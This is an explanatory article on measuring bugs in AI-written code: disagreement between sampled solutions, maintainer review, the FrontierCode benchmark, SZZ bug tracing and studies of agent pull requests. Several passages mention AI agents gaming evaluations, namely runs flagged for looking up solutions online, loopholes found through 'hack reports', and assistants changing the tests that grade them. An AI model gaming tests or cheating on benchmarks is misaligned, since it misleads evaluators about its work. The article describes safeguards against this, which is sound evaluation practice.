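When a team has too many inputs to work out the right results by hand, it can have the assistant solve the same task several times and look for inputs on which the solutions disagree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) call the rate of disagreement "incoherence" in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* and show how it relates to the error rate.

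Let E be the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input, and let I be the probability that two separately generated programs give different outputs. If two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that they disagree therefore can't be greater than the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong:

I ≤ 2E, so E ≥ I / 2

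Suppose the shop's assistant writes the correct rule in 70% of its attempts and "greater than 50" in the other 30%. On an order of 50, two attempts disagree with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30, or 42%. The error rate on that order must be at least half that, or 21%. The true rate is 30%, but the shop can calculate the 21% minimum without knowing the right fee.

Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on two sets of short Python exercises, using ten programs per exercise and 1,000 inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed 69% of the exercises with errors in one set and 66% in the other. For GPT-4o on the first set, the share rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty.

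The method fails when every attempt has the same mistake. If the assistant always writes "greater than 50", its solutions agree on every order and I is zero. In the first set of exercises, the average error rate was 30% overall and still 19% where the programs never disagreed. Adding solutions from other models should help, but the missile-defence programs show that different agents can also make the same mistake. Taking the majority answer as the expected value is risky for the same reason.

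Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, which follows mathematically if each input has only one correct output. Real requests are often less precise, so two correct programs may word an error message differently or return the same items in a different order. These disagreements are still useful because they show where a test could reject correct code over a detail nobody specified.

To decide which of the assistant's tests to check by hand, a team can run several new solutions on each test's input and start with the tests where the outputs differ. It should also check a sample of the others, since matching outputs don't prove that the test's expected value is right.

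### When the tests may count towards a score

Tests that an AI assistant drafted may count towards a score if they meet all of these conditions:

- A person who knows the intent has confirmed the expected values, or the values come from an older version whose behaviour should stay the same.
- The evaluator fixed the tests before seeing the code they will grade, and the assistant under evaluation can neither see nor change them.
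- Every assistant in the comparison faces the same tests.
- The tests have accepted known correct patches and rejected known incorrect ones, on enough tasks to show that their error rates are low enough for the decision.

Checking the last condition can take dozens of tasks. If an evaluator tries one correct patch on each of ten tasks and the tests accept all ten, the true rate of wrongly rejected patches could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the tests would have to accept a correct patch on each of 59 tasks.

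Tests that don't meet all of these conditions can still help during development, but the evaluator should leave their pass rate out of the score. If one of them fails and somebody confirms that the code is wrong, the team should fix the bug. Before counting that bug in a comparison, the evaluator should run the same test on the other assistants' code. Otherwise, the assistant that wrote the most thorough tests will be penalised for finding its own mistakes.

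## Asking maintainers whether they would merge the code

A project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, can object to things that no test checks. At the online shop, a maintainer who knew the shipping policy could notice that "greater than 50" was wrong even though every test passed. The same maintainer might send back a correct patch because it duplicated code from another file. Asking maintainers whether they would merge an assistant's patches covers more than tests do and doesn't require waiting months for bugs to surface. But their answers mix faults in the code with questions of style.

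### Why counting real merges isn't enough

Pull requests can fail for reasons unrelated to the code, so counting the merges a project has already recorded is an imperfect way to evaluate code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests from five agents. Some unmerged ones had failing tests or incomplete fixes, but workflow and timing often contributed too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand and found that reviewers don't always write down why they rejected one, and that merged pull requests can depend on human help.

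A merge may also reflect only the submitter's judgment. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters were much more likely to merge their own pull requests when an agent had written them.

Reviewers may be checking other people's code less closely than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI research projects from early 2024 to mid-2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines. Among "fleet operators", who seem to be people running many agents at once, the share of pull requests with a formal review by another person fell below 30%. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since better code needs fewer of them, but a merge in 2026 may still be weaker evidence of quality than a merge in 2024.

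### How to run a blind review

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing the patches and asking maintainers to judge all of them:

1. Recruit people who currently maintain the project, and show them the patches in the review tool they normally use.
2. Mix in human patches that the project really merged.
3. Hide who or what wrote each patch, and remove giveaways such as leftover debugging files.
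4. Put patches for the same issue in separate sessions, so that reviewers don't compare them side by side.
5. Record the decision and every reason for a rejection. If the reason is a fault, ask for an input that triggers it.
6. Give some of the patches to two reviewers who don't see each other's answers.

Hiding the author matters because reviewers treat code differently when they think an AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and varied which passages they labelled between participants. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it was labelled, and 12 of the 32 said they judged labelled code by different criteria.

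Human patches from the project's history show how often the reviewers would accept work that somebody has already accepted. Double reviews show how far two maintainers agree, but the raw share of agreements is misleading because some would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two maintainers each accept 60% of the patches and agree on 76% of them. If they decided at random at that rate, they would both accept 36% and both reject 16%, agreeing on 52%. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With reviewers this inconsistent, an evaluator needs many patches to detect a small difference between two assistants.

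### METR's study

METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 tasks and found that agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR's own staff reviewed the code. For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

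The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones without being told which were which. The AI patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the AI patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31 had failed. METR included the 31 to check whether valid patches were failing the tests. It found valid patches among them for only one of 27 issues, so the main analysis assumes the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed.

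Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The AI models scored on average 34.9 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. After METR adjusted for the 68% acceptance rate, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or a third after the adjustment. That means they accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

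Several checks support the overall result. Maintainers were no harsher or kinder when they had already seen other patches for the same issue. METR got similar results with a more lenient standard, which accepted any patch the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the gap of 43 points could be due to a strict project or a strict reviewer.

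The assumption about failed patches is more doubtful. The 31 patches were not a random sample, and Aggarwal and Hu's later work suggests that strict tests reject more correct patches than METR's check found. If so, maintainers would have merged some patches that METR counted as rejected, and the true gap is smaller.

### Adjusting for strict or inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers accept only 68% of human patches that had already been merged, so it would be unfair to expect an assistant to reach 100%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets 0.34 / 0.68, or 50% of the human baseline. The test scores don't change, because every human patch passes the tests.

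This is the same correction as for faulty tests, c = (p − f) / (s − f). Here c is the corrected share of mergeable patches, p is the 34% acceptance rate, s is the 68% chance that reviewers accept a mergeable patch, and f is the chance that they accept an unmergeable one. METR's method sets f to zero, which gives 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. If maintainers accepted 10% of the unmergeable patches, the corrected figure would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. An evaluator can estimate f by including some patches already known to be faulty and measuring how often maintainers accept them.

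The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the model's 34% could be anywhere from 43% to 63% after adjusting for the baseline. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Noise doesn't fully explain why maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches. The maintainers had no automated checks to consult, and a project's standards can change after it merges a patch. Most of the rejected human patches seem to have needed only small changes, since maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. But maintainers may have recognised some human patches as code already in the project and approved them for that reason, which would make the baseline too high. METR did not have two maintainers review the same patch, so the study can't separate disagreement between maintainers from these other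 causes.

METR lists other limitations. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again, so the gap doesn't show that the models couldn't write mergeable code. METR told maintainers to ignore whether a patch included tests, which favoured the AI patches. All the runs used one benchmark and one agent setup, and the models are now old. Newer models might do better or worse relative to their test scores.

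The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is consistent with no difference.

### Which rejections count as bugs

METR's maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, and "breaks other code" meant it damaged something else in the project. "Code quality" covered problems such as wordy code or ignored project conventions. Only the first two categories belong in an estimate of bugs.

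Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in patches that had passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 was accepted only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. An evaluator who looked only at acceptance would have missed that improvement. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, which might matter a lot to maintainers but not to users.

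Suppose maintainers review 200 patches that passed the tests and reject 100 of them, 60 for style and 40 for functional faults. The rejection rate is 50%, but the estimated share with bugs is 20%. That estimate depends on how the review form is worded. If the form allows only one reason, a reviewer who is annoyed by the style may tick "code quality" and never mention the bug. If it also asks for an input that triggers each fault, such as "an order of exactly 50" in the shop example, the evaluator can quickly run the code and check.

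Style problems can still lead to bugs later. If a patch copies the free-shipping rule into a second file, both copies work today, but a developer who raises the limit to 60 next year may change only one. The resulting bug would eventually appear in a count of shipped bugs, but it would probably be attributed to the developer who changed the limit.

### How FrontierCode turns judgement into grading rules

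Hiring maintainers to review every new model is slow, and another group of maintainers might answer differently. Cognition's FrontierCode collects maintainers' judgement once and turns it into rules a computer can apply repeatedly. For version 1.0, released in June 2026, Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks from projects they maintain. The assistant gets a short request and the project's general guidelines, and must work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

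The maintainer divides the grading criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, which are desirable but optional. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose the shop's maintainer made correct fees a blocker and gave readable names a weight of 1 out of 10. A patch that overcharged at 50 would score zero even if its names were readable. A patch that failed only the names criterion would score 90%.

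Ordinary tests check most of the behaviour. Such tests can reject a correct patch because its function names or error messages differ from what they expect, as SWE-bench's sometimes do. To prevent this, a language model can adapt the tests, or sometimes the program, to the patch before the tests run. A model that adapts too much could hide a real fault.

Scope limits restrict which files the patch may touch, how many lines it may change and, in some tasks, what kind of change it may make inside a particular function. A language model grades more subjective qualities, such as readability, using the maintainer's written instructions. FrontierCode also requires the tests the assistant writes to fail on the original code.

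Before a task enters the benchmark, its author acts like a lazy or malicious programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The company calls this a "hack report". Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for further loopholes. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosens the criteria if that solution fails. Finally, the author writes four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores rank them sensibly.

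FrontierCode's blockers include more than bugs. One task, from the C++ project jsonschema, asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, so this was not a bug. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

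### What FrontierCode scores mean

A FrontierCode score is not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Because failing patches get zero, it equals:

score = pass rate × average score of the patches that pass

If 55% of patches clear every blocker and those patches average 89%, the overall score is about 49%. The score can never be higher than the pass rate.

Scores also depend on the set of tasks. On version 1.0, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared 29.3% for Claude Fable 5 with 13.4% for Opus 4.8, evidently using the hardest 50. Comparing that 29.3% with Opus 4.8's 51.8% on all 150 tasks would put the two models in the wrong order.

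Cognition released version 2.0 on October 27, 2026. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an assistant that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring piece of code. Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower than before:

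| Model | Version 2.0 | Points lost | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

The gap between the top and bottom models grew from about 11 points to 28. Models that looked nearly equal on version 1.1 may therefore differ considerably on larger tasks with vaguer instructions.

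Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison. Its lead over Opus 5.5 is only 3.6 points, which could easily be due to the choice of tasks if version 2.0 is about as large as version 1.0. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 got this score at its "Xhigh" effort setting, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. At Fable's "Max" setting, the average task cost $44.70 and the score was lower than at Xhigh. At "High", a task cost $6.72. Leaderboards usually show each model's best score, so a team should look for the score at the setting it intends to pay for.

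The models don't all run in the same agent software either. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the programs used, so differences between models may come partly from the software. Version 1.1 also gave a score of zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin, and Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes how Cognition runs Claude models in Devin. Cognition also trains its own coding models, including the SWE series. SWE-2 came sixth of eight on version 2.0, so the benchmark doesn't obviously favor Cognition's models. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blockers are reasonable.

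One of Cognition's headline figures is also unclear. Lu and colleagues first say FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, and later say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". They define misclassifications to include both wrong solutions that pass and correct ones that fail. Suppose an older benchmark made 10 errors of the first kind and 20 of the second. Cutting only the first kind by 81% would leave about 22 errors, while cutting both would leave about 6. Neither version is safe to use in a calculation until Cognition publishes the counts.

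### Bugs that reviewers miss

Maintainers can approve code that doesn't work. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 9 of 30 agent-written performance patches that maintainers had merged gave no significant speedup or made the program slower. Nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

Maintainers also merge flawed code written by people. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Some of the differences probably come from how Cognition designed the tasks, but its audits often found edge cases that the merged code missed. In one project, an AI agent found a security hole in code that the maintainers had merged.

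Little direct evidence exists on how many bugs human reviewers catch in AI-written changes. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their four files but chose not to count how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time spent on labelled code helped. They cite earlier work by Beller and colleagues, in which only 15% of the changes that resulted from code review concerned how the program functioned, and the rest made the code easier to maintain. This is consistent with code review improving code in many ways without being mainly a search for bugs.

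There is more data on AI reviewers. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested them on 584 pull requests, each with one known defect, and the best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. A team that judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate how well it catches defects. These rates don't apply to human reviewers, especially because a language model filtered the defects and might have removed some that a person would have found.

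Whether a reviewer can find a bug depends partly on what they know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong, Claude found all five on every run. The researchers then planted bugs that count as mistakes only under the conventions of a particular business, such as dividing an insurance premium by 365 days even in leap years. Across four AI models, detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%.

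The code alone doesn't show whether an order of exactly 50 should ship free, even though the shop's bug looks like a textbook mistake. Reviewers who haven't read the shipping policy have no reason to object to "greater than 50", so adding more of them won't help. Evaluators should therefore give reviewers the written requirement along with the patch, and some of the known faulty patches in the sample should break a rule that appears only in that requirement.

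## Counting bugs after the code is merged

Reviewers who miss a bug will merge it, as the shop's colleague did with "greater than 50". To count such bugs, an evaluator needs to know which change introduced each one and whether an AI coding assistant wrote that change. Most teams record neither, and guessing afterwards can hide a real difference between the assistant's code and people's code.

### A procedure for one team

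A team can count its shipped bugs in four steps:

1. Label each change when it merges. Record which assistant and model wrote it, whether a person rewrote any of it, and what kind of task it was.
2. Watch every change for the same number of days.
3. When somebody reports an incident or fixes a bug in that time, find the change that introduced the fault and record it.
4. Have people check a sample by hand, including changes with no recorded bug.

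Suppose the shop merges the assistant's shipping rule on March 1 and watches it for 90 days. A customer complains on April 20, and a developer corrects the condition. While making the fix, the developer takes a minute to look up which pull request added the faulty line and notes its number in the bug report. Linux kernel developers do much the same by adding a "Fixes:" line to the description of a fix.

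The sample in step 4 shows how many of these links are wrong and how many are missing. Suppose the assistant wrote 1,000 merged changes, and the team linked bugs to 80 of them. Reviewers who don't know who wrote what examine 50 of the 80 and confirm 35, or 70%. They also search the bug tracker and later fixes for 100 of the other 920 changes, and find three that caused a bug nobody had linked. The estimated number of faulty changes is:

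80 × 0.70 + 920 × 0.03 ≈ 84

This is close to the original 80 only because the 24 wrong links nearly offset the 28 missing ones. The number of missing links is very uncertain because the estimate rests on three found in a sample of 100. The 95% interval runs from about 9 to 78 missing links among the 920 changes. Most of the checking time should therefore go to changes with no recorded bug.

### Finding out what the assistant wrote

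It is hard to label changes as AI-written long after they merge because many assistants leave little trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a June 2026 census of more than 180 million public repositories, found 28,154 commits in its October 2025 snapshot by searching for Claude Code's own account. Also searching for the standard phrases that Claude Code adds to commit messages raised the total to 850,157, or 30 times as many. Even this is a minimum, since developers can remove the phrases.

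The result also depends on whether the evaluator searches commits or pull requests. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work, but the census found only 843 of its commits. Projects often squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name. Claude Code had 850,157 commits in the census but only 5,137 pull requests in AIDev.

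AI-written changes without a label usually end up in the human comparison group. Suppose 15% of an assistant's changes cause bugs, compared with 10% of human changes. If the assistant wrote 40% of the changes counted as human, that group's bug rate will be 12%, and the gap will shrink from 5 percentage points to 3. If the assistant caused fewer bugs than humans, the mislabeling would hide part of its advantage. A company can avoid most of this error by taking the labels from the assistant's usage logs.

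### How long to watch each change

Suppose half of all bugs surface within 120 days, and that a bug still hidden is equally likely to surface on any later day. The share found by day t is then 1 − 0.5^(t/120):

| Days watched | Share of bugs found |
|---|---|
| 30 | 16% |
| 90 | 41% |
| 180 | 65% |
| 365 | 88% |

Teams find only about 40% of bugs in the first 90 days after merging the code, so a team that reports 4 bugs per 100 changes in that period should expect a total of about 10 in the long run.

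The window matters less for a comparison, as long as both groups' bugs surface at the same speed. But if people write the checkout code and the assistant writes a report that managers open once a quarter, the assistant's bugs will take longer to surface. Suppose both cause 10 bugs per 100 changes, but half of the human bugs surface within 60 days and half of the assistant's within 120. After 90 days, the team will have found 6.5 human bugs per 100 changes and 4.1 of the assistant's, so the assistant will look much safer than it is.

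Changes merged shortly before data collection ends have less time to show bugs. If collection ends on June 30, a change merged on June 1 has had only 29 days. The simplest solution is to leave out any change that the team hasn't watched for the full period. The team can instead keep these changes by using survival analysis, a set of methods from medical research, to count each one only for the days it was watched.

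### Tracing bugs with SZZ

If nobody recorded which change caused a bug, researchers usually try to work it out with SZZ, an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It has three steps:

1. Find a bug fix, usually by searching commit messages for words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash".
2. See which existing lines the fix changed or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier commit last changed each of those lines. SZZ treats that commit as the bug-inducing change.

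At the shop, the fix replaces the line containing "greater than 50". The project's history shows that the assistant's pull request was the last to change that line, so SZZ correctly identifies the pull request as the source of the bug.

SZZ can easily give wrong results. If a colleague had renamed a variable on that line before the fix, SZZ would attribute the bug to the colleague. If the developer had tidied up another function in the same commit as the fix, SZZ would also attribute the bug to whoever last changed that function. A commit called "fix typo in the user guide" would lead SZZ to search for the cause of a nonexistent bug.

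SZZ has a more basic problem with bugs caused by missing code. If an assistant omits a check for an empty basket and the checkout crashes, the fix adds the check and deletes nothing, so SZZ has no old line to trace. A change can also cause a bug by deleting a check that the program needed. The deleted line no longer exists, so SZZ can't trace the later fix back to the deletion. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, calls both cases "ghost commits".

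*Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) measures SZZ's accuracy using fixes in which the developers had named the commit that caused the bug. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) cites the results for PyDriller, a tool for analysing project histories that includes a version of SZZ. PyDriller found 67% of the commits that had caused bugs, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused the bugs.

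Errors on this scale can make a large difference look small. Suppose 10% of an assistant's changes and 15% of human changes cause bugs. SZZ flags 67% of the faulty changes in each group and 15% of the harmless ones, so about 39% of its flags are correct. It will flag 20.2% of the assistant's changes and 22.8% of the human ones. The human bug rate will therefore look 13% higher than the assistant's when it is actually 50% higher.

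Newer methods use a language model to find the commit that introduced a bug. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes a system that collects earlier commits to the affected files and has an agent choose among them. The agent searches these commits for short pieces of text from the fix, reads the matches and repeats this until it chooses a commit. A more elaborate version beat all previous methods by 9 to 13 percentage points on four sets of C/C++ and Java bugs, and the simpler version described here did better still. Because the candidates come from the history of the whole file, this approach can in principle handle a fix that only adds lines.

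### Kinds of fault to record

A team that records what went wrong, and not just how often, can see which faults its tests and reviewers miss. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, offer a list of categories. They searched GitHub for commits whose messages blamed an AI tool for a problem, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", and confirmed 230 of them. They also examined 299 conversations between developers and ChatGPT and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. The resulting list has 87 types of issue, including these:

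- **Invented values:** Copilot updated a project to a new version of the security library OpenSSL but supplied a wrong checksum, so the script would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it.
- **The wrong function:** Copilot called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the program needed `selectChunks()`. Both functions existed.
- **Unrequested behaviour:** Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically for no reason.
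- **Missing cases:** The code assumed that its input would be complete and well formed, and the fix was often one added check.
- **Lost features:** While extending a program, ChatGPT dropped methods that it had written correctly earlier in the conversation.

The list can't show how common any of these faults are in AI-written code, because the search found only bugs that somebody noticed and blamed on an AI tool in writing. It also didn't count the AI-written changes that worked.

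The mix of faults also changes between drafting and merging. Tufano and colleagues found a fundamentally wrong approach 54 times in the conversations but only seven times in the commits, probably because developers rarely commit such visibly wrong code. Failures to handle a case are harder to see, and SZZ can't trace many of them.

### Three studies of public projects

Three studies from 2026 followed agents' code in public projects after it was merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, September 2026) covers the largest set of pull requests. The other two are the July study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues and the June census.

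| Study | Changes compared | When they were written | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 33,596 agent and 4,027 human pull requests | December 2024 to July 2025 | Signs of a revert within 90 days of merging |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 agent and 2,275 human merged pull requests in Python projects | November 2024 to November 2025 | Pull requests that SZZ blames for a bug |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits by three agents and by people in the same projects | Up to about October 2025 | Reverts, bug-fix words and a rough form of SZZ |

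All three studies identify the product that wrote a change but not the model behind it. The first two cover Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, while the census's quality comparisons cover Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider. Codex launched in May 2025, so Kraishan's figures for it cover its first few months. None of the comparisons includes an assistant released in 2026.

Kraishan reports a revert rate of 11.5% for human pull requests, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) did not differ significantly from the human rate. The Claude Code figure comes from only 267 pull requests, so the true odds of a revert could be anywhere from 40% lower than the human odds to 36% higher.

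The comparison with humans is loose because all the human pull requests came from 810 repositories where agents had also worked, but only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from those repositories. The revert figure for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from other projects, which may revert changes less often.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched their two groups more closely by taking human pull requests from the same repositories and calendar quarter as the agent ones. They divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal stages. SZZ traced bugs to slightly fewer agent pull requests than human ones in every stage, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021). One such result in four comparisons isn't very surprising, and it would no longer be significant after a standard correction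 for multiple tests.

The share of agent pull requests that SZZ identified as introducing bugs also fell between the second and third stages. The researchers suggest that the agents improved or that developers learned to use them better. But later changes had less time to receive a bug fix before data collection ended on November 20, 2025, and that alone could produce a decline.

Given SZZ's error rates, this study is good evidence that agents don't cause several times as many bugs as people in these projects, but it can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. It also isn't independent of Kraishan's study, because both drew their agent pull requests from AIDev.

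The census found lower revert rates than Kraishan for agents and people alike:

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted in the same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |

Its other two measures need more careful interpretation. Bug-fix words appeared in the messages of 55.4% of Claude Code's commits and 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. This mostly shows that people used Claude Code to fix bugs, so it doesn't mean that Claude Code caused more of them.

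The census's version of SZZ looks at files instead of lines. For each bug fix by a person, it checks whether an AI wrote the previous commit to the same file. For Claude Code, this happened 0.33 times as often as its share of all commits would predict. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. These ratios may be too favourable because they leave out bugs that the agent fixed itself. If developers usually ask Claude Code to repair its own mistakes, few of those mistakes will lead to a human fix. The researchers call this the weakest of their evidence because 15% to 46% of the later commits were missing from their data, so the "previous" commit was often the wrong one.

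### Why one study finds 11% and another 1%

Kraishan's human revert rate is about 7 to 13 times the census's, but both can be right because they measure different things. The census reports reverts as a share of individual commits. Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and checked whether the message of any commit to that file in the next 90 days looked like a revert. A revert found this way may have undone somebody else's work.

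Suppose the assistant's shipping rule for the shop is in `checkout.py`, a file that developers edit often. A month later, a developer adds a discount code to the same file and then reverts that addition. Kraishan's method would count the shipping rule as reverted, even though nobody changed it.

This can account for most of the gap. Suppose 1% of all commits are reverts, and a file receives 12 commits in the 90 days after a pull request. The chance that at least one of them is a revert is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, even if none of them reverts that pull request.

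Kraishan's figures therefore partly reflect how busy and unstable the files were. File activity doesn't explain Codex's low rate, since its files later received slightly more commits than the human ones. Copilot's files received the fewest, so its 12.5% may be less favourable than it looks. Kraishan also notes that the method misses silent rewrites, in which someone replaces the faulty code without calling it a revert.

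Even an accurate count of reverts would mismeasure bugs, because teams revert working changes when plans change and repair many bugs with a new commit instead of a revert. The shop's developer fixed the shipping bug by correcting one line, so it would count as a fix but not as a revert.

Kraishan also counted all later commits to each file and divided the count by the size of the original pull request. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. But its median pull request was 495 lines long and the median human one was 52, so nearly all of the tenfold difference could come from dividing by a larger number.

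### Different tasks and different amounts of review

Agents and people don't do the same work, which affects all of these comparisons. A documentation change is very unlikely to cause an outage. If half of an assistant's changes are documentation and its code is as buggy as the developers' code, it will cause half as many bugs per change as developers who write only code.

The mix of tasks depends on how people use an assistant as well as on the product. In the census, new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests labelled by task but 21% of its direct commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A comparison of Devin's pull requests with another agent's commits would therefore involve different mixes of work. Comparing features with features and fixes with fixes removes part of the problem, though people may still give the assistant the easier tasks of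 each type.

The number of bugs found after merging also depends on how many the reviewers caught beforehand. Suppose two assistants each write 20 faulty changes, and reviewers catch 15 of the first assistant's but only 5 of the second's. The second will ship three times as many faulty changes. In Kraishan's data, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews, while Codex's and Devin's typically received one or two quick ones. The data has no review records for the human pull requests, so Kraishan couldn't check whether agents' code received more scrutiny than people's.

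A team that wants to know how many bugs it will ship with its current reviewers can use the count of merged bugs alone. To judge the assistant's own code, the team also needs to record the bugs that reviewers caught before merging.

### What the less favourable figures count

Other widely quoted reports make AI-written code look much worse. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) found about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in AI-written code as in human code (10.83 versus 6.45). The company, which sells an AI code reviewer, examined 320 open-source pull requests with signs of AI authorship and 150 without. It assumed people had written the 150 but acknowledged that it couldn't confirm this.

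CodeRabbit's figures count problems found by reviewing the code, not bugs that reached users. They include formatting problems and unclear names as well as faults. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI group, while logic and correctness problems were 75% more common. The report also doesn't adjust for pull request length.

The difference is also less certain than the statistics suggest. IT Brief UK reports that CodeRabbit calculated its intervals with a Poisson model, which usually treats each issue as an independent random event. But CodeRabbit says that pull requests with very many issues were much more common in the AI group. When issues cluster like this, the usual Poisson intervals are too narrow.

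CodeRabbit found that gaps in error handling, such as missing checks for empty values, were nearly twice as common in AI pull requests as in people's. If that difference persists after merging, SZZ will miss more of the assistants' bugs than of people's in the repository studies, because a missing check leaves no line to trace.

Several companies have also surveyed managers and engineers about production failures. For New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology leaders. The report says 82% had seen at least one production failure from AI-generated code in the past six months. But its more detailed results call these "challenges" and include compliance and governance issues, so not all were outages or even bugs.

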